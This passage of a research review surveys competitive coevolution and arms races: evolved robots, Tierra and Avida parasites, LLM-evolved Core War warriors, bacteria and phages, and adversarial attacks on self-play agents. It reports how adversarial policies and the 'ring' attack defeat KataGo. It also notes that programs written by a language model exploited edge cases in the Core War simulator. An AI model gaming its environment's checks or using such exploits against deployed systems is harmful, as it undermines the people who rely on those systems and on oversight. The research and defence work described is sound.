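Richard Watson and Pollack reduced the problem to games between numbers in 2001. In one of these games, each competitor is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the one with the larger number in the position where the two pairs differ least. For example, (1, 6) beats (4, 5) because 6 and 5 are closer than 1 and 4, and (2, 4) beats (1, 6) because 2 and 1 are closer than 4 and 6. A competitor that moves from (4, 5) to (1, 6) to (2, 4) beats its previous version each time, yet ends with both numbers lower than at the start.

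In a game this simple, an experimenter can compare the competitors' record of wins with their real quality, which is the size of their numbers. Robots have no such number, so researchers have to infer their quality from further contests.

### Replaying old contests

Researchers usually save the champion of each generation and match champions from different periods. Cliff and Miller's CIAO plots ("Current Individual against Ancestral Opponents") show how each champion does against all earlier champions of the other species. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also matches each champion against later opponents, and its results fill a square grid with one species' generations along each side. If both species improved steadily, the champion from the later generation would win every contest, so predators would win one half of the grid and prey the other. In the first robot experiment, the two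 halves looked much the same, and the champions' average score did not rise over 100 generations.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon ran 500 generations of evolution on creatures made of jointed blocks that fought over a cube. A full tournament, with every champion matched against every opposing champion, would have taken 250,000 contests. They used roughly every tenth champion instead, which cut the number to 2,500 and still let them see long-term trends. They also found the smaller grids of results easier to read. For instance, long runs of similar columns showed that one population had settled on a single type of creature and was only fine-tuning it.

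Such a grid can still mislead, because all its opponents come from one evolutionary history. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) introduced the distinction between local, historical and global progress to address this problem. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) estimates global progress using opponents from separate runs, which have evolved along a different path. Future opponents from the same run also give some indication, but they descend from opponents the robots have already met and may behave like them.

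### Archives and shared rewards

Casas describes three remedies that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed in 1997 and tried on the games Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In fitness sharing, all the competitors that beat an opponent split the reward for it. If ten competitors beat an opponent worth one point, each gets a tenth of a point, while the only competitor to beat a difficult opponent gets the whole point. This protects unusual skills that would count for little in a plain total of wins. Shared sampling picks a small but varied set of strong opponents for the tests. The "hall of fame" is an archive of the best competitor from every generation.

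An archive of past opponents should stop cycling, because a robot that can no longer handle an old strategy will lose to the archived opponents that use it. Nolfi and Floreano tested this by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of the last ten. With the original short-sighted prey, robots kept their strategies for longer and refined them, and their scores in the master tournament rose. They also had a small advantage over robots evolved without the archive.

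With the sharper-eyed prey, the archive again improved the master tournament scores, which measure historical progress, but robots that had evolved without it tended to do better in direct contests. The results varied widely between runs, so it is less certain that the archive harmed the robots than that it didn't help them.

Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that an archive gradually weakens the competition. After 100 generations, a random draw of ten opponents includes on average only one from the latest ten generations. Robots therefore face less pressure to beat current opponents, and the archived ones no longer adapt. Simione and Nolfi add that an archive may contain many opponents but few different kinds, so robots overfit to those kinds and may struggle against others. *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being* (2022) notes that simple archives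 also become unwieldy as they grow, and that later methods try to keep only the useful opponents.

One possible remedy for too little variety is to reward variety directly. Gomes and colleagues tried this with novelty search, which selects robots for behaving differently from current and earlier ones. They compared it with ordinary selection over 30 runs per method, both with an archive of opponents. When predators and prey were both selected only for novelty, they tried a much wider range of behaviour, but the best prey escaped in 37% of their test contests, compared with 50% under ordinary selection. Combining novelty with a minimum standard of success raised the figure to 48%. Selecting for novelty produced more kinds of effective predator, but no method produced stronger prey than ordinary selection.

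### Less harmful parasites

Cartlidge and Bullock drew on biology to address disengagement, where one side wins every contest. Malaria can disable its host and still spread because mosquitoes carry it, but a cold virus spreads by contact between people and does better if its host stays active. They therefore changed the reward for parasites, one of the two competing populations. Ordinary parasites gained from every victory, while moderate ones scored highest when hosts still won 25% of their contests.

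They first tested the idea on a game in the style of Watson and Pollack. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the player with more ones won. Each of 25 parasites had two such strings and counted every position where either string had a one. Random mutation gave hosts about 50 ones on average and parasites about 75, because the chance of a one in at least one of two strings is 1 − (½)² = 75%.

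With ordinary parasites, both sides improved quickly at first. In a typical run, the parasites then began to win everything, and between about generations 75 and 450 both populations drifted back to their random averages of 50 and 75. Parasites with three strings won everything almost at once, and the hosts never recovered. With moderate parasites, the contest continued in every three-string run. The moderate parasites also ended up better than the more aggressive ones, because they still had opponents to improve against.

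Cartlidge and Bullock then evolved sorting networks for 13 inputs, with 30 runs for each combination of population size and parasite type. Moderate parasites produced clearly better networks in populations of 25, and the advantage shrank as the populations grew to 100. Disengagement should follow this pattern, since a small population is more likely to be totally defeated by chance. Cartlidge and Bullock, who returned to the method in 2004, called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. They also suspected that constant restraint had kept the hosts in the simpler game from reaching a perfect score, because an attacker that always holds back never applies the final bit of pressure. They proposed adjusting the parasites' restraint to how one-sided the contest had become.

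### Testing each change on other opponents

Simione and Nolfi's remedy targets what they call opportunistic changes, which help against current opponents and hurt against others. To catch such changes, the algorithm tests robots during evolution against opponents held out of the latest round of training. Simione and Nolfi kept 80 predators and 80 prey, and the two species took turns to evolve in phases of 100 generations. Each phase had four steps:

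1. The program sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which robots they do well against, and takes the strongest opponent from each group.
2. For each of these ten opponents, it picks the robot that does best against it.
3. The ten chosen robots evolve against the ten chosen opponents. In every generation each robot produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if the copy does at least as well.
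4. The program tests the ten evolved robots and the 80 originals against all 80 opponents, gives extra credit for success against strong ones, and keeps the best 80 robots.

The last step will probably filter out a robot that has learned a trick against its ten training opponents but has become worse against the other 70.

Two control versions separated the effects of these steps. The Simplified version kept the filter but chose opponents only by average strength and gave no extra credit for beating strong ones. The Vanilla version had no filter and evolved all the robots against all 80 opponents. Simione and Nolfi ran each version five times for 150,000 generations. The table gives the latest generation at which they could still detect progress. They measured historical progress against earlier opponents and global progress against opponents from generation 150,000.

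| Version | Historical progress: predators, prey | Global progress: predators, prey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 130,000; 140,000 | 80,000; 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000; 140,000 | 90,000; 110,000 |
| Vanilla | None | None |

Standard and Simplified robots trained against ten opponents at a time and made lasting progress, while Vanilla robots trained against 80 and made none, so the number of opponents was evidently not the most important factor. The filter seems to have been the main cause of the progress, since the Simplified version progressed for about as long as the Standard one, though Simplified robots were weaker. Standard robots did significantly better against opponents from both control versions than against Standard opponents. Simione and Nolfi got the same pattern when they repeated all three versions with an obstacle in the middle of the arena.

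Before evolution began, Simione and Nolfi also tuned the robots' speeds so that neither species would reach a perfect or a zero score, which guarded against disengagement.

Nolfi and Pagliuca later compared a simplified form of this algorithm, called Generalist, with three methods that used archives. They ran each method ten times with the same amount of computation. All four produced global progress in the long run, but only Generalist had no periods of decline. The best predators and prey from all 40 runs then competed against each other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards fast captures, Generalist predators averaged 0.57 and predators from a plain archive averaged 0.28. The corresponding scores for prey were 0.72 and 0.51.

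An archive that ten populations filled together came second, with 0.42 for predators and 0.61 for prey. This supports the view that plain archives suffer from too little variety among opponents. The comparison does not show whether a plain archive is better than none, because every version had an archive or a filter.

### Attacking a finished champion

All these comparisons average over many opponents, and even the best method left some robots with a serious weakness. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a Generalist predator that was effective against most prey but helpless against one that made it spin on the spot by moving back and forth in front of it.

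In 1998 Nolfi and Floreano had already searched for such weaknesses deliberately. They took the best robots from their experiments, stopped their evolution, and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. In their first three set-ups, 100 generations were enough to produce opponents with near-perfect scores. One of these set-ups gave the prey better vision, and the master tournament had shown both species improving against a range of opponents. Even there, the champions were still easy to exploit.

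In a fourth set-up, with 13 obstacles and a lamp on each robot, newly evolved prey could still escape the best predators, but in eight runs out of ten, newly evolved predators caught the best prey less than 15% of the time. Those prey could be caught, since predators that had evolved alongside them did so at least 25% of the time in nine runs out of ten. The new predators failed because nearly all of them scored zero at the start, so selection had almost no differences in score to act on. Coevolution had avoided this by supplying easier prey first. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attacker never had any early success to build on.

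Nolfi and Floreano concluded more generally that competition should lead to lasting progress when some strategy can beat all the others and small changes can lead to it. A correct sorting network is such a strategy, because it passes every test. If no such strategy exists, or if evolution is unlikely to find it, the best a population can do is switch strategies to suit its current opponent, so cycling through strategies is not a failure. In that case, they expected selection to favour robots that could change strategy easily or learn to recognise an opponent within their own lifetime.

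The robots were very simple, so their cycling is limited evidence about larger systems. Nolfi and Floreano's first predators had 30 connections in their neural networks, and Simione and Nolfi evolved only 442 numbers per robot. When a better sensor gave the prey more room to improve, the arms race lasted longer, so systems with more to learn may also escalate for longer before they start to cycle.

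Escalation was far from automatic in these small systems, though. Simione and Nolfi wrote in 2019 that earlier experiments had produced no long-term global progress and that cycling was the most common outcome. Their own robots did escalate in skill. The filter that made the robots more general also made their behaviour more complex, which Simione and Nolfi measured by how much a robot varied its speed and direction. Complexity rose for 90,000 generations in the Standard version and 110,000 in the Simplified one, both of which used the filter. It did not change significantly in the Vanilla version, which lacked the filter and did not make the robots more general.

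## Digital organisms, Core War programs and laboratory microbes

The researchers who evolved sorting networks and robots decided in advance what counted as success. Artificial life, the study of lifelike systems built in computers, can work without a predefined measure of success. An experimenter writes a program that copies itself, allows copying errors, and limits memory and processing time. Programs that leave more copies become more common, so selection occurs without anyone setting a goal. Each program's environment is mostly other programs, so contests can arise that the experimenter didn't plan.

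### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Tierra gave each program a turn on the processor. Once the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, usually starting with old or error-prone ones. Copying errors flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

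A program could not overwrite another's memory but could run another's code, which made parasitism possible. The ancestor found its own parts by searching for short markers. Its copying routine was marked 1100 and its end was marked 1110, so one mutation could turn the first marker into the second. A program with that mutation measured its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But when an offspring was near an intact program, it searched for the missing routine, found the neighbour's copy and ran it. According to Ray (1996), in *parasites*, such programs could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

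The parasites did not damage their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space. When hosts became scarce, few parasites were close enough to a copying routine to reproduce, so the parasites declined and the hosts recovered.

Hosts also evolved defences. The original parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely, but when Ray placed it between two programs of 79 instructions, its descendants soon died out. A parasite of 51 instructions later got past this defence, while 14 others of the same length failed. A web page on Tierra, *immunity*, describes hosts repeatedly evolving new defences and parasites overcoming them.

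Some hosts went further and exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the hyper-parasite kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy itself. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a community of closely related programs. Some of their descendants, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour. Cheaters of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between two neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

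Tierra therefore shows that attack and defence can arise without any reward for either. It is weaker evidence of escalation, since many of the new programs were shorter than the ancestor. Their length partly reflected how Ray shared out processor time, because an experimenter who sets no goal still influences the result through the rules. Small parasites flourished when the rule favoured small programs, while programs in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions when it favoured large ones.

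Ray also compared communities with and without parasites. Of 20 sizes of host, only the eight smallest survived 30 million instructions without parasites. When Ray added one type of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. Ray had switched off mutation, so the comparison shows that parasites preserved variety, but it doesn't show whether they made hosts evolve further.

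### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, answered that second question with Avida, the platform on which Wagner and colleagues evolved their predators and prey. Hosts had to perform one of nine logic functions to obtain the resource they needed to reproduce, and all nine earned the same resource. Zaman and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the number of NAND operations it needs, where NAND gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. The simplest functions need one. The hardest, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal and needs five. The shortest program that can perform EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together.

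A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts and parasites both started with only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. Each main treatment had 50 runs, and each run lasted 500,000 time units, or about 7,900 host generations at the ancestor's speed.

| Treatment | What the hosts faced | Complexity the hosts reached |
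| --- | --- | --- |
| Coevolution | Parasites that evolved in response to them | Highest, with EQU in 17 of 50 runs |
| Cured | Evolving parasites for the first half of the run only | Intermediate |
| Frozen | A varied set of parasites, fixed as it stood halfway through an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Replayed | The changing parasites of an earlier run, which could not respond | Intermediate |
| Challenge | One parasite type at a time, against one host type | No higher than without parasites |
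| No parasites | Other hosts only | Lowest, with EQU in none of 50 runs |

An ordinary arms race, in which the side with more of some trait wins, does not explain these results. In Avida, a complex function gives no general protection, because any parasite that performs it can infect the host. Hosts could have escaped by alternating between two easy functions, and the first new function they evolved was nearly always easy, with an average complexity of 1.10.

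Zaman and colleagues found that hosts could not escape the parasites by returning to a function they had abandoned, because the parasites kept their old abilities. The researchers call this retention the parasites' population-genetic memory. Parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Hosts could escape only by evolving functions that the parasites did not yet perform, and these were increasingly hard as the easy ones ran out.

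The challenge treatment tested the explanation by removing the coexisting lineages. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers chose one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host. Hosts and parasites still adapted to each other, but a parasite with only one type of host to infect gains little from keeping its old functions. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites, so reciprocal adaptation was not enough to increase complexity without many coexisting lineages.

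In another experiment, hosts started with EQU alone. Their complexity fell rapidly as they escaped into easier functions, then levelled off at about the level reached by hosts that had started with NOT. The parasites pushed hosts towards unused functions, which increased complexity only when the simpler functions were already in use. EQU also evolved without parasites in 23 of 50 populations in an earlier study, which gave larger rewards for harder functions. The two studies differed in set-up, but the comparison suggests that a designer's graded rewards can also drive the evolution of complexity, as parasites did.

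The hosts also became better at evolving. Zaman and colleagues tried every single-instruction change in the most common host from each run. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them, and a clear difference remained when the hosts compared performed the same functions. A single change of this kind can let a host's offspring escape a parasite. The ability to evolve in this way is broader than the ability to perform EQU, although the researchers tested it only within Avida's nine functions.

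In the study by Wagner and colleagues, predators produced both escalation and chases. The prey made more use of sensory information, as the control group showed, but they also moved among strategies of similar complexity. For instance, zigzagging may need no more information than hiding but work better against a particular predator. The researchers plotted how often each population moved and turned as it evolved. The plotted path was about 75% longer for prey with predators than for prey without, and 27 of the 30 populations with predators settled in a region of behaviour that those without predators never reached.

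Wagner and colleagues then matched prey from different periods with predators from the middle of the same run. The latest prey suffered about a third fewer attacks than the earliest. For part of that time, the prey improved even though their use of sensory information, a measure of complexity, hardly changed. Obstacles had no detectable effect on the prey's complexity, which suggests that the predators mattered because they responded to the prey, not simply because they complicated the environment.

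### Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a game from 1984, programs are written to destroy each other. Players write these programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode and place them in a shared memory that usually has 8,000 cells. The simulated computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Each cell can be read as data or run as code, so a warrior can crash its opponent by writing an invalid instruction where the opponent will run it. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent before attacking.

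Kumar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors for *Digital Red Queen*. Each run proceeds in rounds:

1. The algorithm starts with one warrior.
2. The language model writes new warriors and edits existing ones. Its instructions include a short manual for Redcode.
3. The simulator scores each candidate in battle against the winners of all earlier rounds.
4. The best candidate joins the list of opponents, and the next round begins.

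The score rewards warriors for both surviving and destroying their opponents. In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, the warriors still running share N/T points at each step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half.

Within each round, the search keeps a grid of candidate warriors sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. This protects unusual warriors that are weak but may lead to strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues reduced the grid to a single cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

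They first ran single rounds of evolution, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. Of the human programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Each evolved warrior had adapted to defeat its training opponent and was brittle against others. The group's success also shows that most of these fixed human programs had a weakness that a search could find.

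The main experiment started a separate run from each of 96 human-written warriors, and each run lasted many rounds. Average generality, the share of the 317 held-out human-written warriors that a program beat or tied, rose over the rounds. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human-written programs and tied with another 4%.

Generality also rose when each new warrior faced only the latest winner, so a long history of opponents was not essential for it. The longer history did reduce the number of three-way cycles by 77%. But earlier rounds still influenced the runs with one opponent, because every round started its search from all the earlier winners.

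Runs that started from different warriors gradually became more alike in how they fared against the human programs, but their code did not become more similar. Biologists see the same pattern when species evolve eyes or wings independently. Kumar and colleagues take it as a sign that the contest pushes Core War programs towards a general-purpose style of play. The convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. Part of the slowing within each run also came from the experiment's design, since the newest winner is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth.

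These results support robustness more strongly than most of the robot experiments do, because human programmers wrote the test opponents, which did not share the evolved programs' history. But generality is an average, so it may hide a serious weakness. The algorithm depends on finding programs that do well against earlier winners. Longer runs also involve more search, which may account for some of the improvement.

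The design is also simpler than most real contests. Each run has a single line of descent, and past winners never change in response to new ones. In Avida, by contrast, many lineages of hosts and parasites evolved at once, and Zaman and colleagues found that having many lineages and letting them adapt to each other both mattered. Kumar and colleagues propose letting many warriors evolve together as a next step.

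### Bacteria and their viruses

Researchers can run a similar test on real organisms using bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, because both reproduce quickly enough for a laboratory experiment. They can freeze samples during the experiment and later match bacteria from one period with phages from another, much as Nolfi and Floreano matched robots from different generations.

*Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reports that in early experiments, *E. coli* and its phages typically completed only half a cycle to one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence before a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not overcome. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin's explanation was that many bacterial mutations can alter or remove the molecule to which a phage attaches, but few phage mutations allow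 the phage to attach to the altered molecule or to a different one.

The asymmetry is not always decisive. A long arms race followed when the phage lambda evolved the ability to use a second attachment site on *E. coli*. Koskella and Brockhurst also point out that the early experiments used strains long kept in the laboratory, which may have limited what they could evolve.

The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage Φ2 coevolved for much longer. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations they were in an arms race, in which bacteria became resistant to more types of phage and phages became able to infect more types of bacteria. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) showed that this race then slowed down. Both kept evolving, but increasingly in the fluctuating form of the Red Queen, with different types becoming common and then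 rare in turn.

The 2011 study attributes the slowdown to the disadvantages of being a generalist. Bacteria resist the phage by changing molecules on their surface, which impairs the molecules' normal function. Phages that can infect many types of bacteria appear to grow more slowly. Each further gain in range therefore brings less benefit, until a specialist does as well as a generalist.

If the arms race ends because defence is a burden on the bacteria, reducing that burden should prolong it. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this with six communities on rich food and six on food with a tenth of the nutrients. They took 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each community at six points in time and tested every bacterium against every phage from the same community, a total of 14,400 tests per community.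 In an arms race, phages should infect bacteria from earlier samples more easily than bacteria from later ones. They did so in five of the six well-fed communities but in only two of the six poorly fed ones. In three of the other four, the range of phages that bacteria could resist, and of bacteria that phages could infect, varied over time without a lasting trend.

Food has two effects that the experiment alone does not separate. It reduces the fitness bacteria lose by being resistant, and it supports larger populations, in which bacteria meet phages more often and resistance is more useful. A mathematical model by Lopez Pascua and colleagues suggests that either effect can turn fluctuation into an arms race. *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* (Gómez, Ashby and Buckling, 2015) supports the second effect. Mixing populations living in soil, which should increase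 contact between bacteria and phages, shifted the contest from fluctuation to an arms race. The same two organisms can therefore escalate or fluctuate depending on their surroundings.

### Diversity, memory and the cost of defence

Diversity mattered in both Avida, where many lineages lived side by side, and Core War, where the candidates in each search varied but the list of opponents remained a single line of winners. A designer could supply either kind of diversity without the other.

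Competition can also produce the diversity it depends on. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, measured variety among Avida hosts with the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the population of type i. Parasites raised H by 1.78. Because H equals ln k when k types are equally common, this is equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common types by e^1.78, or about six. When the researchers stopped all mutation halfway through and let the populations settle, parasites still raised H by 1.15, or about a factor of three. This suggests that parasites maintained existing variety as well as encouraging more.

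Results from microbes are mixed. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, started with either one or two genotypes of phage Φ2 and found that having two constrained the arms race. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review, each new host type in an arms race builds on the defences of the last, which usually leaves the host population less diverse. More diverse opponents therefore do not reliably increase escalation, although they may still be a good way to test a defender.

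Keeping past opponents in the competition stops competitors from succeeding with old tricks, but it works best when those opponents can still adapt. In Avida, frozen and replayed parasites made hosts more complex than no parasites did, but less complex than parasites that evolved in response to the hosts. This fits Nolfi and Floreano's explanation for the mixed results of their archive, whose opponents could not adapt. An evolving population preserves some of what earlier opponents could do, as an archive does, but can also evolve new attacks.

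These systems differ most in the disadvantages that defence brings. Broad resistance slows the growth of bacteria. An Avida host that performs several functions is open to more kinds of parasite, which helps to explain why most hosts specialised. A Core War warrior only has to fight, and the main limit on combining defences is a maximum length of 100 instructions, so it gives up relatively little by becoming more general. A deployed AI system is closer to the bacterium, since it has to resist attack without becoming too slow or unhelpful to use. The rise in generality in Core War may therefore overstate how general such a system could become before new defences did more harm than good.

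### The limits of a sandbox

Ray chose a simulated computer partly for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to remove because their code kept changing, whereas the real computer handles a Tierra program only as data. Core War offers the same protection, since Redcode runs only in its simulator. Because of this isolation, neither experiment tested whether evolved skills would work against real software, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that algorithms like theirs could help find weaknesses in real systems before release.

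Core War also cannot show whether competition makes AI systems more aggressive, because crashing the opponent is part of the game. The battles selected among warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote and edited, but they did not change the model's weights, so they give no evidence about how adversarial training would affect its behaviour elsewhere.

Tierra's parasites come closer to the worry about harmful traits, because exploitation evolved without Ray asking for it. They depended on a rule that let any program run its neighbours' code. They show that selection will exploit such a weakness, but they are little evidence of how often real systems have one. The Core War simulator also had weaknesses, and Kumar and colleagues had to add protections after programs written by the language model exploited edge cases, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

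Ray also thought real machine code was poorly suited to evolution because almost any random change breaks the program, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. Language models reduce this problem because they can propose changes that leave a program working. Kumar and colleagues relied on this ability in Redcode, where most random edits produce programs that do nothing useful. Ray's point about containment still holds, but the difficulty of evolving working code now offers less protection than it did in 1991.

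## Self-play in games: superhuman strength and remaining weaknesses

Self-play by reinforcement learning has gone much further than evolution did in Core War, producing chess and Go programs that play far better than any human. Researchers have also trained attackers against some of the Go programs, so games are a good place to check whether stronger programs are also more robust.

### How AlphaZero trains itself

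Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. It has a separate neural network for each game. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

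1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, a tree search follows many possible continuations, guided by the network, and produces a revised set of move probabilities, π.
2. The game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the forecast, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search.
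4. The updated network plays the next game.

Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than p, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate. Its opponent improves at the same rate, so self-play creates a curriculum without anyone having to supply opponents of the right strength.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate its training games. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. Both opponents judged positions using rules that human experts had refined, and AlphaZero had not trained against either, so these results are good evidence of general improvement. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that one program design could be both general and strong.

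AlphaZero trains only against its latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner trained this way can keep cycling through the three moves without improving. AlphaZero's success suggests that in chess, shogi and Go, a version that beats its predecessor usually beats the older ones too.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a smaller experiment with two agents that had the same configuration, one trained with self-play and the other only against a standard opponent. The second agent became specialized in playing the standard opponent, which it beat by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but it lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7.

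### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked self-play agents that controlled simulated humanoid robots in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. These agents had already trained for at least 680 million time steps against opponents drawn at random from an archive of old versions. The researchers froze each "victim" and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could see what the victim did but had no access to its network.

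In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. This "masked" runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, which showed that the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Masking also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games. Strange behavior alone did not explain the adversary's wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

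The attack was less effective in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring rather than falling over, and it did better than ordinary opponents against only one of three victims. The attack also did much worse when the wrestlers had simple four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues think a simpler body gives the attacker fewer ways to influence what the victim observes.

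Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play the ordinary blocker. Mixing in ordinary games largely fixed this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, compared with 48% before. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. These adversaries had to trip the runner physically, so retraining had apparently made the confusing poses ineffective but left the runner with another weakness.

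### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

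There were good reasons to expect KataGo to resist attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that resisting opponents is the main design goal in a zero-sum game. KataGo also searches before it moves, which should correct some of its network's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's own search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so an attacker needed to run the program but did not need to read its weights. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose. This curriculum avoided the lack of early success that had defeated the fresh predators in Nolfi and Floreano's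 fourth set-up.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation KataGo had used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a more effective strategy. The new adversary drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

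More search steps per move, called "visits", made KataGo lose less often but did not solve the problem. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of games. At ten million visits, it still lost 72% of 50 games, although each move at that setting takes over an hour even on high-end home hardware.

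Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from its game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

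### Testing defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already introduced one of them. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made positions with the ring attack under way. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved program. One found an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing.

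The second defence was a deliberate arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might explain the program's weakness in handling large rings.

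| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | Gift trick | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
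| Nine-round arms race | New attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | New attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race shows most clearly why new attackers still won. With enough search, the final defender beat the attackers from every earlier round, so the contest had not simply cycled through the same strategies. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, it had made historical progress without reaching global robustness. Nearly all the successful attackers used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. A human would recognize these as the same trap and avoid them equally easily. KataGo apparently learned to handle each variation it met without learning to handle the trap in general.

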